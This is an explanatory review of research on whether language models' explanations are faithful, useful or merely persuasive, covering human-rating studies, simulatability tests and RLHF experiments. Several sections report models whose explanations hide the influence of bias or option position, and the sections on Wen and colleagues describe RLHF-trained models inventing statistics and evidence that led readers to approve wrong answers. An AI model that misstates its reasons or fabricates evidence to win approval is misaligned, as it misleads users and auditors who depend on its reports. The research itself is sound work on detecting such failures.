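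People can miss an AI's errors even when they have the source in front of them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged whether an AI's answers to reading-comprehension questions were correct. The screen showed the passage of about 150 words that settled each question. Participants accepted 48% of the wrong answers. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 68% of all the answers correctly, compared with 73% for those who saw the same questions without explanations and 77% for those who read explanations written by other participants. These groups had only 15 people each, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

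### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Pafla and colleagues also asked people what they thought of the explanations. People tended to answer less accurately if they found the explanations more helpful (a correlation of -0.26), were more satisfied with them (-0.25) or trusted the AI more (-0.38).

The design made this result likely because half of the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who trusted it completely would have scored 50%, while a suspicious person who read each passage carefully could have scored 100%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, people who trusted it more might well have been more accurate. The correlations also combine written explanations with highlighted text, so they don't describe written explanations alone. The study shows that people who like explanations more can perform worse, but not that they usually do.

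Comparing types of explanation gives reason for similar caution, without relying on the correlations. People trusted sentences taken or paraphrased from the passage significantly more than ChatGPT's explanations, but each group judged 81 of 120 answers correctly.

Ratings did give some indication of whether an answer was right, however. In the Pafla study, people rated explanations of right answers as more helpful and higher in quality than explanations of wrong ones. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the average usefulness rating was 5.3 out of 7 when the model was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. People in both studies could consult the source, so they had some basis for noticing a bad answer. A person's preference for one explanation over another can therefore be a clue to which answer is right, even if the people who give the highest ratings overall are the least careful.

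Warren and colleagues also found that people rated explanations of the model's verdict as more useful than a sentence that only restated it (5.1 compared with 4.7), but were no better with the explanations at deciding when to accept the verdict. The restatement, "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty", gives no reason for the verdict, but people still rated it above the middle of the scale. Its certainty figure may have helped them, since several mentioned using it as a reason for caution.

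People can also both like explanations and benefit from them. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge news articles with help from what they presented as an AI system. Explanations and other aids made the system seem more useful, understandable and trustworthy, and free-text explanations made the crowdworkers more accurate. But the aids could lead crowdworkers to trust the system blindly when it was wrong.

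The journalists' accuracy did not change, perhaps because they already knew how to check a story, though a group of 27 is too small to rule out a modest benefit. People wrote the explanations, drawing on sources such as the summaries on fact-checking websites, so the explanations were better than a model might have produced. Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealized version of what a future system might offer. Their result shows that good explanations can help people who lack expertise, but it does not show that those people could tell good explanations from bad ones.

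## Tests of whether an explanation predicts what the model does

A reader can like an explanation, confirm that it is true and see that it supports the answer without learning why the model gave that answer. In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), a model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It chose option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player as skilled as Silva could certainly take one. With the two options swapped, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders, not midfielders, usually take throw-ins.

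The first explanation is sensible and supports the right answer, but the option's position seems to have affected the model's answer more than anything about football did. A reader could not tell this from the explanation alone. The explanation would pass both a test of human approval and a test of factuality and label support, because neither measures faithfulness.

### Why readers can't judge faithfulness

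Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. Readers judge plausibility instead. Gold labels don't help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should reveal the bad reasoning behind it, and a measure based on the correct answer would give that explanation a lower score.

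Tests of human utility have a different flaw. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's answers.

They also doubt that any method will ever be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies a complicated process and will misdescribe it for some inputs. They recommend measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of rejecting a method after one counterexample. The throw-in example shows that a model's explanation can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens.

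### Auditing a model and teaching a reader

Unfaithful explanations do the most harm when people use them to decide whether to trust a model. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy and gives the doctor white blood cell counts and serotonin levels as its reasons, when it actually used the number of days since the patient's last appointment. The doctor could confirm that the blood results are accurate and still be misled, because the prediction doesn't depend on them. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that someone will reoffend, and suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

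Real models also give inaccurate explanations of their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) changed details of the questions to see which affected a model's answers, and compared these with the details its explanations implied were important. On one task the explanations hid the influence of social bias, so an auditor who relied on them could clear a biased model. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the decision.

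If a student asks for the value of 5! (five factorial), a faithful explanation might be that the model had memorized the answer, which teaches the student nothing. Agarwal and colleagues say the student needs a plausible explanation instead, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. But a convincing explanation of the wrong method would also be plausible, so the student needs an explanation that is true and supports the answer, whether or not the model used the same method. Factuality and label support therefore cover most of what teaching requires, but an audit also requires faithfulness.

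Agarwal and colleagues say that medicine, finance and law need faithful explanations, while education and storytelling need plausible ones. The reader's purpose is probably a better guide than the field, since a doctor may only want to learn about epilepsy, and a school may want to audit a tutoring system before buying it.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed a test that compares an explanation with the model's own behaviour. They call it *counterfactual simulatability*, and it has four steps:

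1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model writes related questions, called counterfactuals.
3. A reader uses the explanation to infer how the model would answer each new question. The researchers discard any question that the explanation doesn't settle.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

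Unlike leakage-adjusted simulatability, this test uses new questions, so an explanation gains little by simply naming the original answer.

*Precision* is the share of the remaining questions for which the reader correctly predicted the model's answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when an explanation applies to a more varied set.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The new questions are whether sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly, and whether salmon can swim. The explanation doesn't imply an answer to the salmon question, so the researchers discard that question. The reader expects "yes" to the other three. If the model answers "yes" for sparrows and "no" for penguins and ostriches, one of the reader's three predictions is correct, so precision is 1/3.

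One of Chen and colleagues' similarity measures ignores common words such as "can", then divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the two questions combined. "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can penguins fly?" share one word out of three, as do the other two pairs, so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

The example also shows that this standard is very different from factuality. The model's precision was lower because it answered correctly about penguins and ostriches. A model that wrongly answered "yes" to all three questions would have a precision of 1, because its false explanation would accurately describe how it answers.

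True explanations can also have low precision. GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim, people there don't commonly eat pork, and bacon is pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

To check the method, Chen and colleagues took questions a model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect an explanation that clearly doesn't match the model's behaviour, even if people might find it persuasive.

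### Precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA. They tested each model both when it reasoned before answering and when it justified its answer afterwards. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Reasoning first made no clear difference, although one might expect it to produce more faithful explanations.

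They then tested whether the more plausible explanations were also more precise. For each question, they correlated people's plausibility ratings of the four explanations with the explanations' precision scores, then averaged the correlations over all questions. The average was 0.012 by Pearson's measure, which uses the scores themselves, and 0.021 by Spearman's, which uses only their order. The plausibility raters agreed with one another much more, with correlations of 0.388 and 0.376.

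Chen and colleagues define plausibility as people's preference based on an explanation's factual correctness and logical coherence. They found that explanations readers considered true and coherent were no better than others at showing how the model would answer related questions. Because their definition combines preference with accuracy, this result is a problem for both sides of the dispute.

The agreement between raters shows that the plausibility ratings were not just noise, but it doesn't show how reliable the precision scores were. On StrategyQA, only about six of the ten questions written for each explanation were usable, so a single unexpected answer could change precision by around 17 percentage points. If reliability was only 0.2 for the precision scores and 0.388 for the plausibility ratings, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.14. The observed correlation is far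 below that, so a strong relationship is unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

Readers can also make the wrong prediction because their factual assumptions differ from the model's. In one case, a model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea gave the weights of both, and the new question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would use for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

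The study's biggest gap is that nobody predicted the answers without an explanation. A precision of 80% might mean that the explanations were very helpful, or that readers could have done just as well from the original question and answer.

The same gap affects *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extended the test to longer texts by checking how many points from an explanation appeared in the model's output for a new input. Human annotators measured GPT-4 Turbo's precision at 81% to 89% for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical suggestions. But an explanation that a summary should include the key event would be right about almost any summary, and a reader could guess that without the explanation. The medical figures are also less certain, because the system that split explanations into separate points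 was correct only 57% of the time.

### Predictions with and without explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without a model's explanation. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no decisions in seven areas, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave a company. Five other language models then predicted each model's decision on a second case from the same dataset, which differed from the first in no more than two details, such as the patient's age. They predicted it first without the model's explanation of its first decision, and then with it.

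For all 18 models, the explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement this represented:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the normalized gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%. The normalized gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. A gain of 100% isn't achievable because a model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, and even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%.

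These averages combine tasks with very different gains, such as 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. An auditor reading the explanation would conclude that the victims' sex played no part, but the second answer suggests that it did. One reversal could be chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Such cases may not be typical. In the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made highly misleading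 explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not.

An explanation that helps predict what a model does may not report the model's own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced prediction gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. A model with no access to how the first one reached its answer therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of that benefit probably comes from reasons that many models weigh in similar ways.

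The models' own explanations still had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage could also arise if a model gives weight to the same details when it decides and when it writes a justification, without observing its own decision. In either case, an auditor can learn a little about that particular model from its explanation.

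The benefit may also depend on the orderly format of these cases, in which an explanation can name the few details that matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictor models, from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves improved the weaker predictors' predictions but worsened the stronger ones', because the explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong. This matters for auditing because auditors often look for unusual behaviour.

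### Human readers

The predictors in those two studies were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested 28 student volunteers. The students saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a related question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the related question, first without an explanation and then with one. Their instructions were to predict the model's answer, whether or not they agreed with it.

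Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The change depended on how the researchers had produced the related question.

| How the related question was made | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Changing an assumption ("If there were a president instead of a king...") | 36% | 40% | +4 |
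| Adding relevant facts | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replacing a key term with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Changing a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest change is only six predictions and could easily be due to chance. Also, no group made both predictions without an explanation, so there is no measure of how much people improve simply by trying again.

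The table shows why the choice of questions matters. When the new question is nearly the same as the old one, people can do well by predicting the same answer, so an explanation adds little. People still have to guess when the new question changes something the explanation doesn't mention. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the new question.

Students' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Hong and Roth describe cases in which a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a student wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. An explanation can therefore make people feel they understand a model when they have learned little about it.

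Hong and Roth report much larger gains for language models acting as readers, averaging about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. Unlike the students, these models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 35.8% to 65.9%, but most of this apparent gain came from guessing more often. The share of questions it guessed on rose from 44.2% to 77.2%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 80.8% to 85.4%.

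These model readers made the same predictions as the students only about 60% of the time. The gains found by Mayne and colleagues don't have this problem, because their predictors always had to choose, but the gains may not carry over to people.

### Informative explanations and likeable ones

The 2023 and 2026 results can both hold because they come from different comparisons. Mayne and colleagues compared having an explanation with having none, while Chen and colleagues compared more plausible explanations with less plausible ones for the same question. Explanations can be informative in general even if the ones people prefer are no more informative than the rest.

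Suppose predictors are right 66% of the time without an explanation. A model writes four explanations, which readers rate 5, 4, 2 and 1 for plausibility. With these explanations, the predictors are right 75%, 77%, 77% and 75% of the time, respectively. The average gain is 10 points, but the correlation between plausibility and accuracy is zero. A developer who always chose the highest-rated explanation would do no better than one who chose at random.

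The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues had no test without explanations, and the main test by Mayne and colleagues used newer models on different tasks and didn't include people's plausibility ratings. Confirming the account would require both measurements for the same set of explanations.

The lack of correlation may also apply only to explanations of the same question. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared different models, using GPT-4o to rate plausibility and activation patching to estimate faithfulness. Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run to see which ones affect its output. Models with more plausible explanations tended to have more faithful ones, although the paper urges caution because it compared so few models. A newer model's explanations could therefore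 be both more convincing and more faithful than an older model's, even if the most convincing of several explanations for the same answer were no more faithful than the others.

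## Selecting and training models on human approval

Developers can use human approval to choose which of several explanations a user sees, or to train a model to write explanations that people will approve of. When Wiegreffe and colleagues selected explanations by approval, the selected explanations contained more new information and supported the answer better. In a later experiment, however, models trained for approval became more convincing without becoming more accurate, although other researchers dispute the reason.

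### Choosing the best of five

Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 could usually write an acceptable explanation within a few attempts but couldn't tell which attempt was the good one. They built a filter to choose for it, in four steps:

1. GPT-3 writes five explanations of the gold label. One is its default, made by taking the most probable next word each time, and the other four involve some randomness.
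2. Three crowdworkers say whether each explanation is acceptable.
3. A smaller language model learns to predict these verdicts from the question, the gold label and the explanation. The researchers had about 5,000 explanations per task for training it and adjusting its settings.
4. For a new question, GPT-3 again writes five explanations, and the filter returns the one it considers most likely to be acceptable.

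The random explanations were usually worse than the default. On CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted them only about half as often. But for about four in five questions, all three accepted at least one of the five explanations, so a good filter could usually select an acceptable one. The table shows how often each selection method chose an explanation that all three raters accepted.

| Way of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
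|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

The full filter did better than GPT-3's own probabilities on both tasks. It also did nearly as well on SNLI when new raters made the judgments (35.0%), so it had not just learned the habits of particular workers.

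The filter chose an explanation other than the default for 156 of the 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 91 of the 250 SNLI items. For these items, raters scored both the chosen and the default explanation on separate qualities, from -1 to 1.

| Task | Explanation | Factuality | Grammar | New information | Label support | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Default | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
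| CommonsenseQA | Filter's choice | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SNLI | Default | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | -0.2 | -0.5 |
| SNLI | Filter's choice | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

On these CommonsenseQA questions, the share of ratings in which people found information both new and relevant rose from roughly 41% to 81%. One question is where an auditorium might have only a single person speaking, and the gold label is "university campus". The default explanation was that auditoriums are for lectures, with no mention of a campus. The filter selected the explanation that universities often use their auditoriums for lectures, which links the reason to the answer.

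The gains are smaller across all 250 test questions because the filter kept the default for the other 94. On average, new information rose by about 0.4 instead of 0.6.

The increase in new information is surprising, since Wiegreffe and colleagues had found almost no correlation between new information and acceptability. Some of it may come from the randomness. If the default only restates the question, almost any alternative will contain something new. The researchers could have checked this by asking raters to score a randomly chosen alternative on the same qualities. Randomness is less likely to explain the improvement in label support, because most of the random explanations were worse than the default overall.

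When explanations were selected for human approval, factuality fell slightly on CommonsenseQA, and the drop was statistically significant. This makes sense because each added claim could be false. On SNLI, factuality rose by a similar amount, but that change wasn't significant.

On both tasks, the filter given only the explanation, without the question or answer, achieved more than half of the full filter's improvement over random choice. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that shallow features such as grammar and factuality may influence what people accept. But an explanation can also reveal a lot about its question. A model could learn to recognize "After peeing, the bladder is empty" as a restatement without access to the text it restates. The full filter can't have been selecting for grammar alone, because its choices were less grammatical than the default explanations.

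In new head-to-head comparisons, raters preferred the filtered GPT-3 explanations to CoS-E's 93.5% of the time, up from 78.9% before filtering. Against ECQA's, the preference rate rose from 45.7% to 70.1%. Raters still couldn't see the wrong options, which put ECQA at a disadvantage, and they agreed very little about individual pairs (alpha of 0.05). The votes show a strong overall preference for GPT-3, but they are a poor guide to which of its explanations were better.

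With the filter, the preference for GPT-3's explanations over those in e-SNLI rose only from 40.7% to 43.2%, and people still chose the human explanation 49.9% of the time. The filter had replaced fewer of the default explanations on this task, and for about half the items none of the five explanations was unanimously accepted. The filter also made some poor choices. In one example, the premise describes two men in kilts, one with bagpipes and the other with a drum, and the hypothesis says that both hold bagpipes. The default explanation correctly mentioned the drum, but the filter selected one saying that men in kilts don't necessarily hold bagpipes, which supports "neutral" rather than the gold label, "contradiction".

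### Confident writing and missed errors

The filter's raters knew which answer to treat as correct, but people who rate a chatbot's replies usually have to judge for themselves whether a reply is right, and they may rely on its tone.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied how errors affect people's ratings of summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors in representing the information in the request, lowered it much less.

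Raters may have cared little about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. Either way, training a model on their scores penalizes false statements only slightly.

A second experiment suggests that people missed most of the errors. Hosking and colleagues gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, checked the texts for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to respond.

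| Style | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the authoritative texts were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the reverse. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

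The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three texts. They could also see how confident each text sounded, which may have affected their own judgement. The gap between their results and the crowdworkers' is much more convincing, at more than 20 points for the authoritative texts.

Asking about factuality separately therefore didn't solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues also found that people marked a response as less factual when it belonged to a different prompt, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the separate rating. Separate questions still helped somewhat, because people who had checked for errors first gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did.

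### Training a model for approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people will approve of, and then adjust the language model until it writes outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of confident mistakes, the reward model can learn to give them high scores.

Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that training on human feedback (RLHF) may make models more assertive. Texts that seemed more assertive tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models whose texts were rated equal in quality. But the models came from different companies and differed in many ways, so RLHF may not have been the cause.

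Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, a small Llama 2 model received a long passage and a question about it with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained it with two different reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs. They rewarded it for passing two simple tests, because they had found that people mostly checked programs this way.

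People then judged the outputs. For the passage questions, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program.

| Task | Reward during training | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people approved | Mistaken judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
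| Passage questions | Judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passage questions | General preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. They seemed to be trying just as hard, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training. Most of them also became less accurate individually, so a few unusually gullible people can't explain the result.

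Wen and colleagues found that the model invented evidence even before RLHF, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the model made up statistics to defend its answer to a question about academic journals, and the reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The arguments' label support had improved without a matching improvement in their truth.

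Readers could have found some of these faults with more time. The three-minute limit was short for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the study doesn't show how people would have done without it.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the more serious objection that major bugs may account for much of the experiment's result. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim.

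They mainly object that the training gave the model almost no chance to learn to answer correctly. The code cut each passage so short that, by their estimate, nearly nine in ten of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. Since neither the writer nor the judge could usually tell which answer was correct, the model could earn more reward only by arguing better.

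Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, showing the full passage to both models. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they kept the other changes but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The original team replied that many developers have to shorten texts to save computing power. The team had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. It is reasonable to study this, since users often read explanations without checking a source. But the paper described its method as standard RLHF, and readers wouldn't have known from that description how little information the models received.

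The critics corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human readers, so the original measurements still show that people approved more wrong answers after this particular training. Those measurements are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, and they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in a current chatbot.

### Rewarding explanations that help

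Developers could instead reward explanations for helping someone answer correctly. Joshi and colleagues tried this with a score called GEN-U, which uses two small language models in place of a human reader. Both answer several questions related to the original one, but only one of them sees the explanation. For each related question, the explanation scores:

- 1 if the model without it is wrong and the model with it is right,
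- 0 if both are right,
- −1 if the model with it is wrong.

The explanation's GEN-U score is the most common of these values. An explanation that leads the reader to a wrong answer scores −1, however persuasive it is. Using related questions makes it harder for an explanation to score well by giving away the original answer.

Joshi and colleagues trained T5-Large using GEN-U as the reward, then repeated their test with people. In that test, an explanation is "useful" if a person answers incorrectly before reading it and correctly afterwards.

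| Measure on StrategyQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Useful explanations | 15.06% | 17.01% |
| Not useful | 44.10% | 40.20% |
| Unsure (people were right both times) | 40.82% | 42.79% |
| Model's own accuracy | 67.03% | 65.06% |

Useful explanations increased by about 2 percentage points, and those that left people with a wrong answer fell by about 4. Both improvements are small. The larger one amounts to about 18 of the roughly 460 test questions and could be due to chance. The model's accuracy fell slightly. GPT-3, which did not have this training, still did much better on the same test.

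The reward was a weak substitute for human benefit. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), GEN-U's association with human utility was 0.227, which is better than the 0.035 for the model's own accuracy. But an explanation could still easily help a small language model and not a person. Joshi and colleagues say they would need a more accurate score to achieve larger gains. They couldn't have people score the explanations during training because the method requires new scores too often.

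GEN-U can also reward a false explanation, such as the claim about the bladder's lining, unless the related questions expose the mistake.

### Why selection and training gave different results

One likely reason is that the filter's raters knew which answer was supposed to be right. They could still approve of a false or empty explanation, but they never saw an explanation for a wrong answer, so they couldn't be persuaded to accept one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a convincing argument for a wrong answer could win approval.

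Two comparisons support this account, both from training a model rather than choosing from a few explanations. Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. In the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, a model trained on a preference-based reward learned to answer correctly once it and the reward model both had access to the passage. Intensive training on a reward therefore doesn't have to make a model misleading, if the reward depends on information that can separate right answers from wrong ones.

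The strength of the selection probably matters as well. A filter can only choose from what the model already writes. Suppose a model puts an invented statistic in 1% of its explanations, and a filter picks one of five independent explanations to show the user. The chance that at least one of the five contains an invented statistic is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, so even a filter that picked such an explanation whenever possible would show one less than 5% of the time. RLHF changes the model itself, so the same preference could make invented statistics common.

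None of these studies varied both factors in the same experiment. Researchers could do so by having two groups judge the same explanations, one that knows the right answer and one that doesn't, then using each group's judgments both to choose the best of five and to train a model. The findings on assertiveness suggest that raters who don't know the answer would favour confident errors even when their judgments are used only to choose the best of five, since Hosking and colleagues found that people overlooked such errors before any model was trained on their judgments.

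The filter may also not work as well for a chatbot that explains its own answers, because it was trained only on explanations of gold labels. If it were given five explanations of a wrong answer, it would presumably select the most convincing one.
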